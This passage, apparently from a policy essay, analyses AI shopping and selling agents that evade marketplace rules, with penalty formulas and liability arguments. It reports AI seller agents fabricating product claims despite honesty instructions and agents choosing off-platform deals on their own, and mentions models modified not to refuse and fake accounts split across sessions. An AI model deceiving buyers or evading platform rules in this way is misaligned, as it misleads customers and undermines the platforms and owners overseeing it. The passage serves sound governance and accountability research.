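The deterrence condition assumes that someone compares the gain with the expected loss, but an agent may not do this, even when it is the one losing sales. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AI sellers that wrote their own product listings. Under competitive pressure, the sellers' fabrication rate (roughly the share of added claims that were false) was 63% to 80%, even though they were instructed to be honest.

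The researchers designed a reputation penalty for a platform that can see complaints but not whether a claim is true:

penalty = b × (1 + 3.6r) × (complaint rate − 7.5%)

Here b sets the overall strength and r is the seller's reputation, from 0 to 1. The rule imposes no penalty while complaints stay below 7.5%, because even honest sellers get some mistaken complaints. For the same excess of complaints, a seller with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much as one with a reputation of 0. The larger penalty compensates for buyers checking trusted sellers less and so complaining about them less often. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a penalty proportional to complaints.

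The penalty reduced sales for agents that lied but barely changed what they wrote. They became more honest only after the program added a short note each time their score fell. The note asked them to reconsider what might have caused the drop and didn't mention honesty. When the agents kept this note for the rest of the run, the fabrication rate fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two open models, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3, and by 17 and 34 points in GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A neutral note at the same moments had almost no effect.

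These models are much less capable than those of late 2026, which may connect a lost sale with their own conduct without being prompted. The tests also concern false advertising, not extra accounts or side deals. Still, they are a good reason not to assume that an agent will learn anything from having one account closed. If the shop's agent starts each job with no memory of the last, a penalty can work only if it leads a person to change the agent's instructions, design or training.

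### Who should pay

Kolt (2026) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that the usual ways of controlling human agents, such as incentives, monitoring and enforcement, may work poorly on AI agents, which act very fast and make decisions that are hard to interpret. Penalties should therefore fall on people and firms, preferably whoever could have prevented the evasion most cheaply.

If the shop's owner ordered the off-platform deal, the penalty should fall on her. She can prevent the deal simply by not ordering it, and she gets part of the $100. Penalising the vendor instead would make its honest customers pay for her choice.

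If the owner asked only for the lowest price and the agent decided on its own to leave the platform, the vendor is usually better placed to act than the owner. Suppose the vendor's agents handle 100,000 jobs a year on the platform and take 0.5% of them elsewhere. An owner who posts 20 jobs a year would see this happen about once a decade. The vendor could find 500 cases a year by checking its logs.

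Those 500 cases cost the platform $50,000 in fees. If it detects ten of them (2%), it would have to charge the vendor $5,000 for each to make the vendor bear the full loss. The vendor would then fix the agent if the repair cost less than $50,000 a year. A $5,000 charge would be far too harsh for a shop owner who never asked for the deal and can't retrain the agent. She should still pay the fee her agent avoided, so that she doesn't profit from the mistake. eBay's rules already allow it to charge this fee to sellers who complete a sale elsewhere.

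Many vendors have no contract with the marketplace, so the marketplace would have to make agreeing to these charges a condition of admitting their agents. To avoid the charges, a vendor might also block all direct payments, including permitted ones. Marketplaces could reduce that risk by publishing their payment rules in a form that agents can read and by charging only for clear breaches.

An owner who told an agent to make an off-platform deal would have a reason to blame the software. A platform could offer a lower penalty to any owner who produces a mandate or a complete log showing that she didn't ask for the deal. This would also give honest owners a reason they otherwise lack to keep and share such records. An owner could still give the order secretly, outside those records, so the reduced penalty should remain high enough to deter evasion.

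A vendor that builds evasion into its product should bear nearly all of the penalty, though Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity shows that suing a vendor can be slow and uncertain.

The vendor and the company that trained the underlying model may be different firms, and test purchases could help show which is responsible. If five vendors' agents all propose side deals when they run on one model, and stop when the vendors switch to another, the model is the likely cause. If only one vendor's agent does it, whichever model it uses, that vendor's instructions or tools are the more likely cause. A model developer can't know every marketplace's terms, so charging it for each breach would be unreasonable. It would be more reasonable to expect the developer to test for this behaviour, warn vendors about what it finds and correct the behaviour in the next version.

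### What training and refusal can add

BazaarBench showed that some models follow orders to cheat far more readily than others. Developers could train models to check a marketplace's terms and to refuse to open accounts under made-up identities.

Training should help most when nobody wanted the agent to evade the rules, because then nobody will try to get around the training. An agent that tells the shop's owner, "This would break the platform's rules. Should I pay through escrow instead?" solves the problem with almost no trouble for her. If she tells it to break the rules anyway, she can no longer claim she didn't know.

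An agent's refusal can also deter an owner who wants to evade the fee, if she has little to gain. The shop and the freelancer would save $35 on the checkout job. If the owner's usual agent refuses, finding and setting up another might easily take more than $35 worth of her time. But a ticket broker who expects to make $119,227 from one concert would pay for another model, or run an open one that someone has modified not to refuse.

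A model can refuse only what it can recognise. If our freelancer runs her five accounts in five separate sessions, each copy of the agent sees a single account with a plausible name and an honest-looking bid. To detect the scheme, the agent would have to ask every user for proof of identity, and most of them would have only one account.
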